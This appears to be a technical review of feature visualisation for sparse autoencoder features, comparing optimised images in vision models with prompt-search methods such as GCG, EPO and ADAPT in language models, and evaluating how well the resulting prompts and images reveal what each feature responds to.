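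Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the whole of each of the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The SAEs used TopK with 32 active features and had 16 times as many features as inputs. Many of the features Bozoukov describes concern animals. Some respond to animals facing left or right, others to body parts, and those in later layers to particular kinds of dog.

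Bozoukov found the optimised images for these layers very abstract and often hard to interpret without dataset examples, although the images and examples usually agreed. A monosemantic feature can therefore have an obscure image, since the optimiser has to produce something as complex as a left-facing animal from noise. Bozoukov did not systematically compare these images with images of neurons, so the difference between feature and neuron images may be larger or smaller here than in the early layers.

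### Ratings of features in vision transformers

The largest comparison of neurons and SAE features in image models used no optimised images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers. The three were an ordinary classifier, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. For each layer they chose an SAE that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

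Kim and colleagues displayed each feature using existing photographs. Many features in early layers are active in only a few patches, so it is hard to tell from a whole photograph what activated them. They therefore also showed the patches with the highest activation, and added associated class labels, which were most helpful for late layers.

Raters then saw 640 of these displays per layer, drawn at random from neurons and features, without knowing which was which. They marked each as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). The raters were the researchers and 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features represented things that take effort to recognise, such as the space between two objects or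 a vanishing point.

Random sampling and blind rating make this much better evidence of a general difference than Gorton's examples. Three things limit what it says about monosemanticity:

- The comparison may have been an easy one for the SAEs. If the neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, as the set-up suggests, they were unlikely to be meaningful in the first place. The neurons that Gorton studied were better candidates.
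- The raters saw only the strongest responses, so a feature could score 1 and still respond to unrelated things at lower activations.
- They judged whether a display was interpretable, and a display with two obvious groups of patches might also qualify.

In a separate exercise that did not include neurons, the researchers annotated 6,600 SAE features, 200 from each layer, assigning each to a category such as colour, line, texture or object. Low-level categories dominated the early layers, and objects became more common in later layers. The categories also included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", so the annotators did not assume that every feature has one clear meaning.

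Kim and colleagues also found curve detectors in the second layer of the ordinary classifier and tested them with artificial curves. Each detector responded consistently to curves at its own angle, and together they covered the full circle of angles. This kind of measurement has now worked for SAE features in two very different architectures. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the transformer's neurons leave some angles uncovered.

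### Why the study used no optimised images

Kim and colleagues rejected optimised images as less effective than top photographs and less interpretable in vision transformers. They cite earlier work for this and do not report a test of their own on SAE features. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to generate images for neurons in vision transformers, and paired each image with the photographs that most activated the same neuron. The images were recognisable for the feed-forward layers, but not for the keys, queries and values inside the attention layers.

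The way transformers divide images into patches may explain part of the difficulty. Kim and colleagues describe a feature in the classifier's first layer that fires for L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within one patch. The patches in that model are 16 pixels wide, and the random shifts in the usual optimisation recipe can be just as large, so they would tend to suppress a pattern that has to stay aligned with the grid.

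Kim and colleagues found position detectors, features that respond to a certain row, column or patch whatever the image shows there. They identified these by measuring how much a patch's position reveals about whether the feature is active, and displayed each one as a map of its average activation. No optimised image could make the meaning of such a feature clear, because it might contain almost anything in the right place.

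Top patches can also mislead because attention moves information between patches, so the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) estimated which patches caused SAE features in CLIP to activate, and often found different patches from those with the highest activation. The top patches for one feature suggested an open mouth, but the feature also depended on eyes and a nose and was better described as a roaring face. Inserting the patches selected by this method restored the activation more effectively than inserting the most active patches. Some of the raters' interpretations in Kim and colleagues' study may therefore have been clear but incomplete. Optimised images do not have this weakness, because the optimiser can change any part of the image that affects the target.

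### Optimised images for DINOv3 features

*Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a blog post by Preston Jensen, applies gradient-based visualisation to a recent transformer. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, summarises an image in an embedding, which in the small version that Jensen used is a vector of 384 numbers. Jensen trained an SAE with 12,288 features on these embeddings and made an image for each feature by maximising the cosine similarity between the image's embedding $x$ and the feature's decoder direction $d_i$:

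$$\cos(x, d_i) = \frac{d_i \cdot x}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}.$$

To keep the images readable, Jensen used random crops, a total-variation penalty and an untrained transformer that generates the pixels.

Dividing by the length of $x$ makes this target different from the plain projection onto the decoder direction. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, feature 1 detects concept A and has decoder direction (1, 0). Adding concept C to an image of A raises the projection from 1 to 1.71 but lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.92, because C also activates the other neuron. The cosine target therefore discourages extra content that changes the direction of the embedding. It still differs from the feature's activation, since C alone scores 0.71 on it but does not activate feature 1.

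Jensen's gallery includes features whose images resemble corn kernels, screws and a triumphal arch. For eight features, Jensen also shows the four ImageNet photographs that activate each feature most, as a check. The gallery has no images for single coordinates of the embedding, so it cannot show how much the SAE features improved on those coordinates.

The images also have recurring distortions. When Jensen tried to recreate photographs from their embeddings, the results were too saturated, had too much contrast, and misplaced or duplicated objects. In an earlier version of the post, Jensen reported that their cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.9 and that it can be hard to tell whether a distortion comes from the method or from DINOv3. A feature's image may therefore show several copies of an object even if the feature doesn't respond more strongly to several.

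Two strawberry features show how Jensen dealt with this ambiguity. The image for feature 1511 contains one large strawberry, and the image for feature 2314 contains many, so the features could differ in their response to number or to size. Jensen first shrank a single strawberry in steps. Feature 1511 became weaker and feature 2314 stronger, until the strawberry was only about 30 pixels wide. Jensen then added more strawberries of the same size, which had the same effect, so both size and number mattered.

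Another test showed that feature 1511 depends on the strawberry being whole, which the optimised images had only hinted at. Its activation was 0.511 for a large whole strawberry but only 0.067 for a large sliced one, while feature 2314's activation fell only from 0.218 to 0.160. Jensen concludes that feature 1511 is for single, large, whole strawberries and that feature 2314 is for many small ones, whether whole or sliced. The second description is less secure, because the reported slicing test used one large strawberry, and feature 2314 responded moderately to it. The optimised images were useful for deciding what to test, but they would not have given the correct description of feature 1511 on their own.

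### Images from a steered generator

Researchers can also picture an SAE feature without searching for an input. They take the embedding of an ordinary image, increase one feature, and give the result to a generative model that turns embeddings into pictures. A project from June 2024 did this with an SAE trained on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Only about 35% of the SAE's 163,840 features were ever active on those photographs.

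The project started from a fixed template image with embedding $x$, which the SAE rebuilds as $\hat{x}$. It changed feature $i$ from its current activation $f_i$ to a chosen value $a$, and then added back the part of the embedding that the SAE had failed to rebuild. The new embedding is

$$x' = \hat{x} + (a - f_i)\,d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (a - f_i)\,d_i.$$

The procedure therefore amounts to moving the template's embedding along the feature's decoder direction. The diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 then produced a picture from $x'$. With the same template, one feature turned the subject into an American robin, another produced three of something, and a third showed the subject being held.

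A person who looked at 200 of these pictures judged that 88% clearly showed the intended change. But the pictures don't show what activates the feature in the way that optimised images do. Gradient ascent measures the target at every step, even with a generator prior, whereas steering never measures the feature's activation on the finished picture. The picture shows what Kandinsky produces when the embedding moves in a certain direction, and its natural colours and coherent objects come from Kandinsky's training.

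The project set $a$ to 7.5 times the highest activation found in the dataset, but some features still barely changed the template, including those for text and fine compression artefacts. These features may have had a clear meaning that Kandinsky could not render. Passing each finished picture back through CLIP and the SAE would show whether it activates the intended feature.

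## Searching for text that activates a chosen feature

Gradient ascent on an image makes small changes to pixel values. The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token such as "dog" can't be altered slightly. Feature visualisation for language models therefore keeps the same objective but uses prompt search, which looks for a sequence of tokens that strongly activates the chosen neuron, direction or SAE feature.

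### Why gradient ascent fails on tokens

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector learned in training. A feature's activation changes smoothly with these vectors, so researchers can use gradient ascent to find vectors that activate the feature strongly. But the optimised vectors are rarely the embeddings of real tokens. To get text, researchers have to replace each vector with the embedding of the nearest token, and the feature may then no longer activate strongly.

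Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and that a feature's activation is the product of the coordinates. Gradient ascent ends at (1, 1), where the activation is 1. If the vocabulary has three tokens, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), the two nearest to (1, 1) have an activation of 0. The token at (0.2, 0.2) has the highest activation, 0.04, although it is the furthest away.

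Another approach assigns a probability to every token at every position. At each position, the model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and gradient ascent adjusts the probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise and a temperature. As the temperature falls, each average moves closer to the embedding of a single token, but the gradients become less reliable.

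Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used this method on a small model and found short sequences that activated neurons more strongly than texts from a corpus search. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT, a larger model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, describe that attempt as unsuccessful and cite it to show that activations can be low after real tokens replace the optimised vectors. Another project on BERT avoided this problem by using the optimised vectors themselves to represent the neurons, but people cannot read those vectors as text.

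The alternative is to work with real tokens from the start. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens, so no search can try them all. Even changing a single token in one prompt gives about 600,000 possibilities. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they choose the few candidates they test.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) changes one token at a time and uses the gradient to choose promising replacements. It represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's usual embedding, so the model's input is unchanged. The gradient with respect to this vector has an entry for every token that could go at that position.

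Let $f$ be the target, $h_i$ the embedding that the model receives at position $i$, and $E_v$ the embedding of token $v$. The gradient's entry for token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$g_{i,v} = E_v \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

The difference $g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$ estimates how much the target would rise if token $v$ replaced token $u$. For example, suppose the gradient with respect to $h_i$ is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0, 1), so its entry is −1. A token with embedding (1, 0) has an entry of 2, so the estimated gain from the swap is 3. One backward pass gives these estimates for all 600,000 swaps.

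Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe GCG as an optimiser for SAE features. With the activation as the quantity to maximise, it works as follows:

1. Start from a prompt, for example a random sequence of tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to obtain the gradient's entry for every token at every position.
3. Pick a position at random and replace its token with one sampled from the $k$ tokens with the highest entries there. Do this several times to produce a set of candidates.
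4. Run the model on each candidate and measure the feature's actual activation.
5. Keep the best candidate and return to step 2.

Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG for 50 iterations on six 10-token prompts in parallel, with $k = 512$ and 32 candidates generated per iteration.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding, while a swap replaces the whole embedding. To test how well the gradient predicts the effect of a swap, Cardoso and colleagues re-examined GCG runs for 50 SAE features. For each feature, they generated 64 new candidates with the gradient and 64 from the language model's predictions, then recorded which ones raised the activation. Among the gradient's candidates, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely than the rest to raise the activation, but a few raised it a lot, so the group accounted for a disproportionate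 share of the total gain. Many swaps that helped had poor estimates, and most of these involved punctuation and formatting tokens.

As with images, if the target is the feature's activation after the threshold is applied, the gradient is zero while the feature is inactive. GCG then becomes a random search until a candidate activates the feature.

GCG is also greedy. It keeps the best candidate from each iteration, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even when much better prompts exist. Cardoso and colleagues found that runs from the same starting prompt could reach quite different activations, depending on which swaps the algorithm sampled.

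### Beam search

Beam search needs no gradient. It builds a prompt from left to right and uses the language model's own predictions to decide which tokens to try:

1. Start with a set of short sequences, called the beam.
2. For each sequence, sample several likely next tokens from the model's predictions, and append each one to a separate copy of the sequence.
3. Measure the feature's activation on all the longer sequences.
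4. Keep the sequences with the highest activations as the new beam, and return to step 2 until they are long enough.

A single forward pass gives both the feature's activation and the predictions for the next token, so the search needs no backward pass and can test many more candidates at each step. Cardoso and colleagues used a version called BEAST with a beam of 128 sequences and 32 continuations for each, or 4,096 candidates per step. The search took ten steps, one for each token of the prompt.

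The predictions also tend to keep the text plausible, since the algorithm never tries a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. This is a disadvantage if the feature responds to such a token.

Beam search also cannot change an earlier token. Cardoso and colleagues point out a related problem when the target is the activation at the last token, because every new token moves the position where they measure it. They give the example of a feature that fires only for the token "foo". A search that can only append tokens would end with "foo foo foo", while a better prompt might have a single "foo" after a more suitable context.

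### A penalty for text that is not fluent

GCG on its own usually produces a jumble of languages, punctuation and word fragments, because its objective has no term for readability and only a tiny fraction of possible prompts are readable. The usual remedy, which resembles the penalties on images, is to subtract the prompt's average cross-entropy from the objective. Cross-entropy is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

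For a prompt $T$ with tokens $T_1, \dots, T_n$, let $P(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$ be the probability that the model gives to token $T_i$ after seeing the tokens before it. The average cross-entropy and the new objective are

$$H(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}), \qquad L_\lambda(T) = f(T) - \lambda H(T).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between activation and fluency. Thompson and colleagues measured ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and found that 12-token passages had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.5% per token. The standard deviation was 1.1. They treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6, roughly two standard deviations above the average, as within the range of ordinary text.

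Once a word has appeared several times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to its appearing again. Text that only repeats a word therefore has a very low cross-entropy, so the text with the lowest cross-entropy is not the best. For this reason *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, compares methods mainly on prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

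The language model used to measure fluency can differ from the one that contains the feature, as long as both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that measuring fluency with a larger model makes the prompts easier to understand, though it takes more computation.

No single value of $\lambda$ suits every feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the model that Cardoso and colleagues used, the highest activations in the dataset are typically much larger in later layers, so the same $\lambda$ has less influence there. Also, some features respond to ordinary phrases, while others reach a high activation only on unusual text.

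### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), the algorithm in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, uses several values of $\lambda$ at once and leaves the choice to the person who reads the results. It keeps a population of $M$ prompts, one for each of the weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$:

1. Start with $M$ prompts of the same length, either random or supplied by the user.
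2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty, with respect to the one-hot vectors.
3. Make $r$ copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with one of the $k$ best tokens for that position.
4. Measure the activation and cross-entropy of all $M \times r$ candidates.
5. For each weight, choose the candidate with the highest $L_\lambda$. The chosen prompts become the new population.

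With a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$, this method is the same as GCG. Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts, eight weights between 0.1 and 10, and 32 copies of each prompt, so each iteration tested 256 candidates.

This example of step 5 uses invented prompts and values. Suppose a feature responds to bridges, the population has two prompts with weights 0.2 and 1, and there are three candidates to choose from.

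| Candidate | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We walked across the old bridge" | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | **0.5** |
| "old bridge river bridge span bridge" | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| "bridge]] pont bridgeBrücke >>" | 8.0 | 11.0 | **5.8** | −3.0 |

At a weight of 0.2, the jumbled text in the last row scores highest, because it has the highest activation and its poor fluency lowers its score by only 2.2. The ordinary sentence scores highest at a weight of 1. These two prompts form the new population, and the next iteration changes one token in copies of each.

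All three candidates are on the Pareto frontier, which consists of the prompts that no other prompt beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Yet the middle candidate has disappeared from the population. It would have won at any weight between 0.25 and about 0.86, so a wider set of weights covers more of the frontier. But some prompts on the frontier cannot win at any weight. For example, a fourth candidate with an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 5.5 would be on the frontier, but one of the first two candidates would always score higher.

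The same candidate may win for several weights and fill several places in the population. Thompson and colleagues tried forcing the winners to be different, but the algorithm performed substantially worse. Allowing repeated winners means the population can fill up with near-copies of one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's weak results in their comparison to this, since it uses its computation on variations of one idea while their version of GCG develops six prompts independently.

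EPO's own remedy is to restart every 30 iterations. At each restart, it picks a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight, and discards the others. The frontier immediately gets worse because only one prompt remains, but within ten iterations the new population is typically better than the old one at every level of fluency. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, and the final frontiers still varied widely.

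Results vary partly because EPO changes only one token at a time. Suppose a feature responds to "strawberry", which the model splits into "straw" and "berry". Replacing "red apple" with "strawberry" would raise both activation and fluency, but the search would first have to pass through "red berry" or "straw apple". If that intermediate text scores worse than other candidates, the search never reaches "strawberry".

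A run of 300 iterations took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Each feature needs its own search, so the total compute grows with the number of features. Scanning a large dataset takes the same compute whether researchers record the activations of one feature or thousands. Prompt search therefore takes less compute than scanning a dataset for a few features, but more for a whole SAE.

### EPO for SAE features

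Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to neurons, the model's output scores and random directions in the residual stream, and suggested SAE features as a valuable next step. Later in 2024, a project applied EPO to SAE features from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Its version of EPO used eight weights between 1 and 20 and ran for 750 iterations, with 128 candidates for each weight and 20 adjustable tokens in each prompt.

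The project also changed how the algorithm makes candidates, sampling each replacement from the language model's predictions for that position so that the new token was likely to fit the text before it. In 80% of cases, the gradient still limited the choice to the most promising tokens. Each of the other tokens in the prompt also had a small chance of changing at the same time, so a typical candidate had two or three changed tokens. One candidate in ten also had a token moved to another position. With these larger changes, the search can replace "red apple" with "strawberry" in one step.

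The fluency penalty made the search keep opening prompts with word fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because Gemma gave them high probabilities when no text came before them. Low cross-entropy can therefore reflect a quirk of the model rather than text that people would call fluent. The project solved the problem of opening fragments by placing the usual opening of a chat message before every prompt.

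### Proposals from other language models

Graham and colleagues address the single-token problem by using a second language model at regular intervals. Their basic version of EPO runs for 150 iterations with eight prompts of 36 tokens, and starts three times from different pieces of web text. They add two kinds of larger change.

Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. It asks GPT-4o to write grammatical paraphrases of the high-ranking prompts, at least one close copy of the best prompt, and new texts that test different guesses about what activates the feature. GPT-4o receives no description of the feature or dataset examples. EPO then adds GPT-4o's texts to its candidates and continues to improve them token by token.

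EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the algorithm keeps the quarter of the tokens on which the feature is most active. It also keeps each remaining token with 25% probability, to preserve some of the sentence's structure, and LLaDA fills in the rest. In a 36-token prompt, LLaDA rewrites about 20 tokens.

As with image patches, the tokens on which a feature is most active are not necessarily the ones that cause it to activate. A feature might fire on a full stop because of a name at the start of the sentence, and EPO-Inpainting would then keep the full stop and might replace the name. If it did, the new prompt would have a low activation and probably be rejected in favour of other candidates, so there would be little harm beyond a wasted proposal.

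At the intervals above, EPO-Inpainting adds only roughly 3.5% to the running time and EPO-Assist roughly 13%. An EPO iteration takes about 1.05 seconds on the hardware used, a call to LLaDA about 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o about 6.8 seconds.

Using GPT-4o in the search also makes it less clear where the text came from, as a generator prior does with images. If EPO-Assist returns a coherent sentence about a football match, GPT-4o may have added the match to make sense of a few strongly activating tokens. However, EPO-Assist selects prompts by their measured activation, whereas a picture from a steered generator isn't selected this way. Replacing individual words would show which parts of the sentence affect the feature's activation.

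### ADAPT

ADAPT combines beam search with GCG and adds rules to keep the prompts different from one another. Cardoso and colleagues designed it for SAE features after finding that GCG's results depended heavily on the starting prompt. Starting from text generated by the language model worked better than starting from random tokens in most of their comparisons, but it did not guarantee a good result.

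ADAPT uses beam search to find starting sequences for its main search. It begins with 5,000 single-token sequences and runs three independent beam searches, each with a beam of 30. Besides appending tokens, it inserts likely tokens in the middle of a sequence, so it can improve the context before the final token. It returns the best sequences found at any stage, regardless of length. If a feature responds to only a few tokens, trying thousands of starting tokens makes the main search more likely to begin with the feature already active.

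**Mixed mutations.** ADAPT's main search runs for 25 iterations. Each iteration changes a prompt in one of two ways, chosen at random with equal probability in the experiments. One is GCG's gradient-based token swap. The other replaces a token with one sampled from the language model's predictions, which needs no backward pass. If the prompt is shorter than the intended 10 tokens, the prediction-based step inserts a token instead. ADAPT uses both methods because, when tested, GCG's gradient undervalued many useful tokens that the model's predictions supplied.

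The three beam searches produce three groups of prompts, and each group always keeps its own two best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates from any group that improve most on their own group's previous best, but no group can take more than twice its proportional share. There are four of these open places if the next iteration uses the gradient, and 14 if it uses only predictions, because that step takes less compute and can handle more prompts. The whole population is therefore 10 or 20 prompts. These rules prevent a group that finds a high activation early from pushing out the others, which may be developing a different and eventually better kind of prompt.

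**Delayed fluency penalty.** The weight of the penalty starts near zero and rises during the search. At iteration $i$ it is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(i - m)}},$$

where $m$ is the iteration at which the weight rises fastest and $s$ sets how sudden the rise is. With the authors' maximum of 3, and invented values of $m = 15$ and $s = 0.5$, the weight would be 0.02 at iteration 5, 1.5 at iteration 15 and 2.98 at iteration 25. A prompt's score is

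$$f(T) - \lambda_i \max(0,\; H(T) - \theta),$$

so text whose cross-entropy is below the threshold $\theta$ escapes the penalty completely. The threshold removes the reward for making fluent text even more predictable, which in EPO can favour repetition or stock phrases.

Cardoso and colleagues delay the penalty so that the search finds an activating pattern before it makes the text more fluent. When they added a constant penalty to GCG, larger weights led to lower activations. The penalty affects which prompts survive during ADAPT's search, but at the end ADAPT returns the prompt with the highest activation in the population, whatever its cross-entropy. EPO instead returns a range of prompts, so the researcher can compare a fluent one with a less fluent one that activates the feature more strongly.

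### What each search maximises

These algorithms all work with any target that a forward pass can measure, but the gradient steps also need the target to be differentiable. The published versions for SAE features use different targets, which alone can make their results differ.

The 2024 project maximised the projection of the residual stream onto the feature's decoder direction. This also rewards other concepts that overlap with that direction, as the two-neuron layer showed. In one case the search chose a word fragment that was probably strongly linked to the feature's effect on the model's output, not to what activates it. The project also left out the SAE's bias and scaling, so its values measure a different quantity from the recorded activations of dataset examples, and a ratio of the two is not meaningful.

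ADAPT maximises the SAE feature's activation at the last token. Graham and colleagues use either the highest activation on any token or the average over all tokens. Some of the values they report are negative, which suggests that they measured the feature before applying its threshold.

Three invented prompts of four tokens each show how much the choice matters.

| Activations on the four tokens | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
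|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 9, 0 | 0 | **9** | 2.25 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | **8** | 8 | 2 |

The search finds a different prompt for each target. The mean suits a feature that is active throughout a passage, such as one for French text, but it understates the activation of a feature that fires on a single word. Graham and colleagues found that the maximum suited their benchmark better, partly because they compare against the dataset examples with the highest maximum activation.

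The choice of target also affects how to read the prompt. In the language models that these searches study, a token can influence later tokens but not earlier ones. If the target is the maximum activation and the feature peaks on the third token, the tokens after it have no effect on that activation. They come from the fluency penalty or chance, so they are not evidence about the feature. With a last-token target, every token in the prompt can affect the activation, but the feature must then respond before the model has processed any later text.

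Researchers do not have to write all of this software themselves. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open framework for optimising text, includes objectives based on a model's internal activations. Its example of a custom objective measures the projection onto a chosen direction, which could be an SAE feature's decoder direction.

### Activating two features at once

Prompt search can also look for text that activates two features together. Adding their activations is the obvious objective, but the search can then maximise one feature and ignore the other. The 2024 project tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum of the two activations before settling on the L0.1 norm, which Cardoso and colleagues adopted for ADAPT. For activations $a$ and $b$, neither of them negative, it is

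$$\lVert (a, b) \rVert_{0.1} = \left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}.$$

Suppose one prompt activates two features at 10 and 0, and another activates both at 4. The first prompt has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but the second has the higher L0.1 norm, 4,096 to 10. Raising each activation to the power of 0.1 makes an increase from zero to a small value count far more than an increase from a small value to a large one, so the search raises the norm most by strengthening the weaker feature.

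The minimum would also be higher for the second prompt, but it doesn't rise when only the stronger feature's activation increases. If the activations go from 4 and 4 to 6 and 4, the minimum stays the same, while the L0.1 norm rises to about 5,000. Using the L0.1 norm therefore lets the search make progress on either feature.

The 2024 project added a constant to both activations before applying a ReLU, so that slightly negative values still contribute and provide a gradient when a feature is inactive. The ReLU also stops one very negative value from ruling out an otherwise promising prompt.

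The fluency penalty is harder to weight. If two features both have activation $a$, their L0.1 norm is $1{,}024a$, so a penalty weight chosen for a single feature would have almost no effect on the combined objective. Raising the weight does not necessarily help. The 2024 project could not get both features to activate with the penalty at a reasonable strength, so it used a very low weight.

For some pairs of features, no choice of weight produces text that activates both well. Cardoso and colleagues measure both features on the same token, so if each responds to its own narrow set of words, no token may activate both. They had more success pairing a feature that fires on particular words with one that responds to the general subject of a passage, because the final token can be one of those words while the earlier tokens establish the subject.

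## How well prompt search recovers what an SAE feature responds to

A prompt search is meant to let a person work out what a feature responds to. Activation is much easier to measure than understanding, so most of the evidence comes from comparing how strongly a feature activates on an optimised prompt and on existing text. Only one of the studies below asked people to rate how clearly the prompts showed a feature's pattern.

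### Neurons and random directions

The first detailed results are for neurons. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on Pythia-12B, an openly available language model with 12 billion parameters. Neuron 5 of layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce examples, and EPO's prompts for it contain "for example", "i.e.", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Some contain misspellings such as "exmaple", which a dataset search would find only by scanning a great deal of text. Others combine several triggers, as in "ie example, if", and activate the neuron strongly, which suggests that it responds to several phrases separately and that their effects add up.

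Thompson and colleagues compared these prompts with the 64 examples that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for ordinary text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more. But the search was unreliable, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting prompts. Prompts that raise the activation above 5 nearly always involve examples, while many unrelated prompts can produce lower activations. A single run that reached only 2.4 might therefore never have turned up the word "example".

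EPO's prompts activated neuron 1000 of layer 3 more strongly than its strongest dataset example, which reached 4.6, but they had no single theme. Some contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", while others contained list numbers such as "1:" or the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not easily make sense of the neuron even at its highest activations, so a more successful search would not have helped.

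They also tested EPO on 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts aligned with these directions more strongly than the best text in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset text aligned slightly more strongly, so EPO's advantage came from text that was unlike the dataset.

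### SAE features and their labels

The 2024 project that applied EPO to SAE features began with feature 234 of a GPT-2 Small SAE, chosen because its number has three consecutive digits. Dataset examples suggested that the feature responds to text about legalisation or decriminalisation. On the first attempt, EPO produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more strongly than any dataset example, though the dataset was small, with 24,576 passages of 128 tokens (about 3 million tokens). EPO also found a prompt that strongly activated both this feature and one for Wonder Woman on the same token, which the project's members had failed to do by hand in a few minutes of trying.

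For Gemma 1 2B, the project picked features that had looked interesting in its earlier research and showed the results for nearly all of them. Most of the prompts matched what the dataset examples had suggested, including those for the features for animal shelters, antonyms and the word "quite".

The exception was feature 10681, which the project had labelled "something is prohibited". The optimised prompts were mostly about meetings, and the project concluded that the label seemed wrong. The new reading also needs checking, because the search maximised the decoder projection and an overlapping concept could have produced the prompts about meetings. Running ordinary sentences about meetings through the SAE's encoder would show whether they activate the feature.

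Feature 5373 responds to repeated tokens. The repetition is obvious even in its most fluent prompts, but one of the prompts with the highest activations also contains "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans". This fragment is not repeated and probably scored well only because the feature makes the model more likely to output it. Someone who did not know the pattern could easily mistake "shenan" for a clue. Comparing several prompts reduces this risk, because the repetition appears in all of them.

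Some features in larger models also have wrong labels. Neuronpedia is a public website that shows dataset examples for SAE features, along with descriptions written by a language model. Graham and colleagues found a feature that fires mostly on the number "1" but had a misleading description. They gave GPT-4o the description and the top dataset examples and asked it to write strongly activating text, but the text activated the feature only weakly. The EPO methods found prompts that activated it strongly without using the description or the examples. For another feature, the dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts reached higher activations by mentioning famous people from the past.

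*SAEExplainer* (2026) approaches the same problem by improving the descriptions and generating text from them. Neuronpedia described one feature as instructions for web development, but texts written from that description did not activate it. A more specific description named the programming language Dart and some of its objects, and texts written from it activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. Text written from a description can therefore exceed the dataset's highest activation without a prompt search.

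All these cases were chosen for illustration, so they don't show how often labels are wrong.

### Optimised prompts and dataset examples

Researchers use the activation ratio to compare features with different scales. A ratio above 1 means that the optimised prompt activated the feature more strongly than any example in the dataset. The ratio depends on the dataset as well as the search, because a larger dataset usually contains a stronger example.

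Graham and colleagues used this ratio in the SAE-feature part of their benchmark, ContextBench. They selected 205 features by hand from the middle and later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, excluding features that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. They compared the methods using each one's most strongly activating text among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

EPO's text beat the best dataset example on 95.1% of features, compared with 96.9% for EPO-Inpainting and 94.9% for EPO-Assist. The figure was 17.3% for GPT-4o, which worked from the Neuronpedia description and the dataset examples. The two extensions also beat standard EPO more often than they lost to it, by 60% to 37% for EPO-Inpainting and 57% to 38% for EPO-Assist.

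These percentages probably describe about half of the 205 features, since Graham and colleagues repeat them almost unchanged in an appendix that covers only the 102 Gemma features (95.1% becomes 95.9%). With about a hundred features, EPO-Assist's lead over standard EPO is too small to be sure of.

The average ratios are less reliable than the win percentages. EPO's texts averaged 3.1 and EPO-Inpainting's 3.8, which would mean that they activated features three to four times as strongly as the dataset did. But one dataset example had a ratio of 35, when none should exceed 1, so for at least some features the activation measured in the benchmark must differ from the recorded value used as the divisor. This doesn't affect the win percentages, because every method's result for a feature is divided by the same value.

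The upper limit of 9 is also high. It is almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues report for 12-token passages of the Pile, although they used a different model and shorter texts. EPO's better results on SAE features therefore don't contradict the finding that it did slightly worse on random directions, where the limit was 6.

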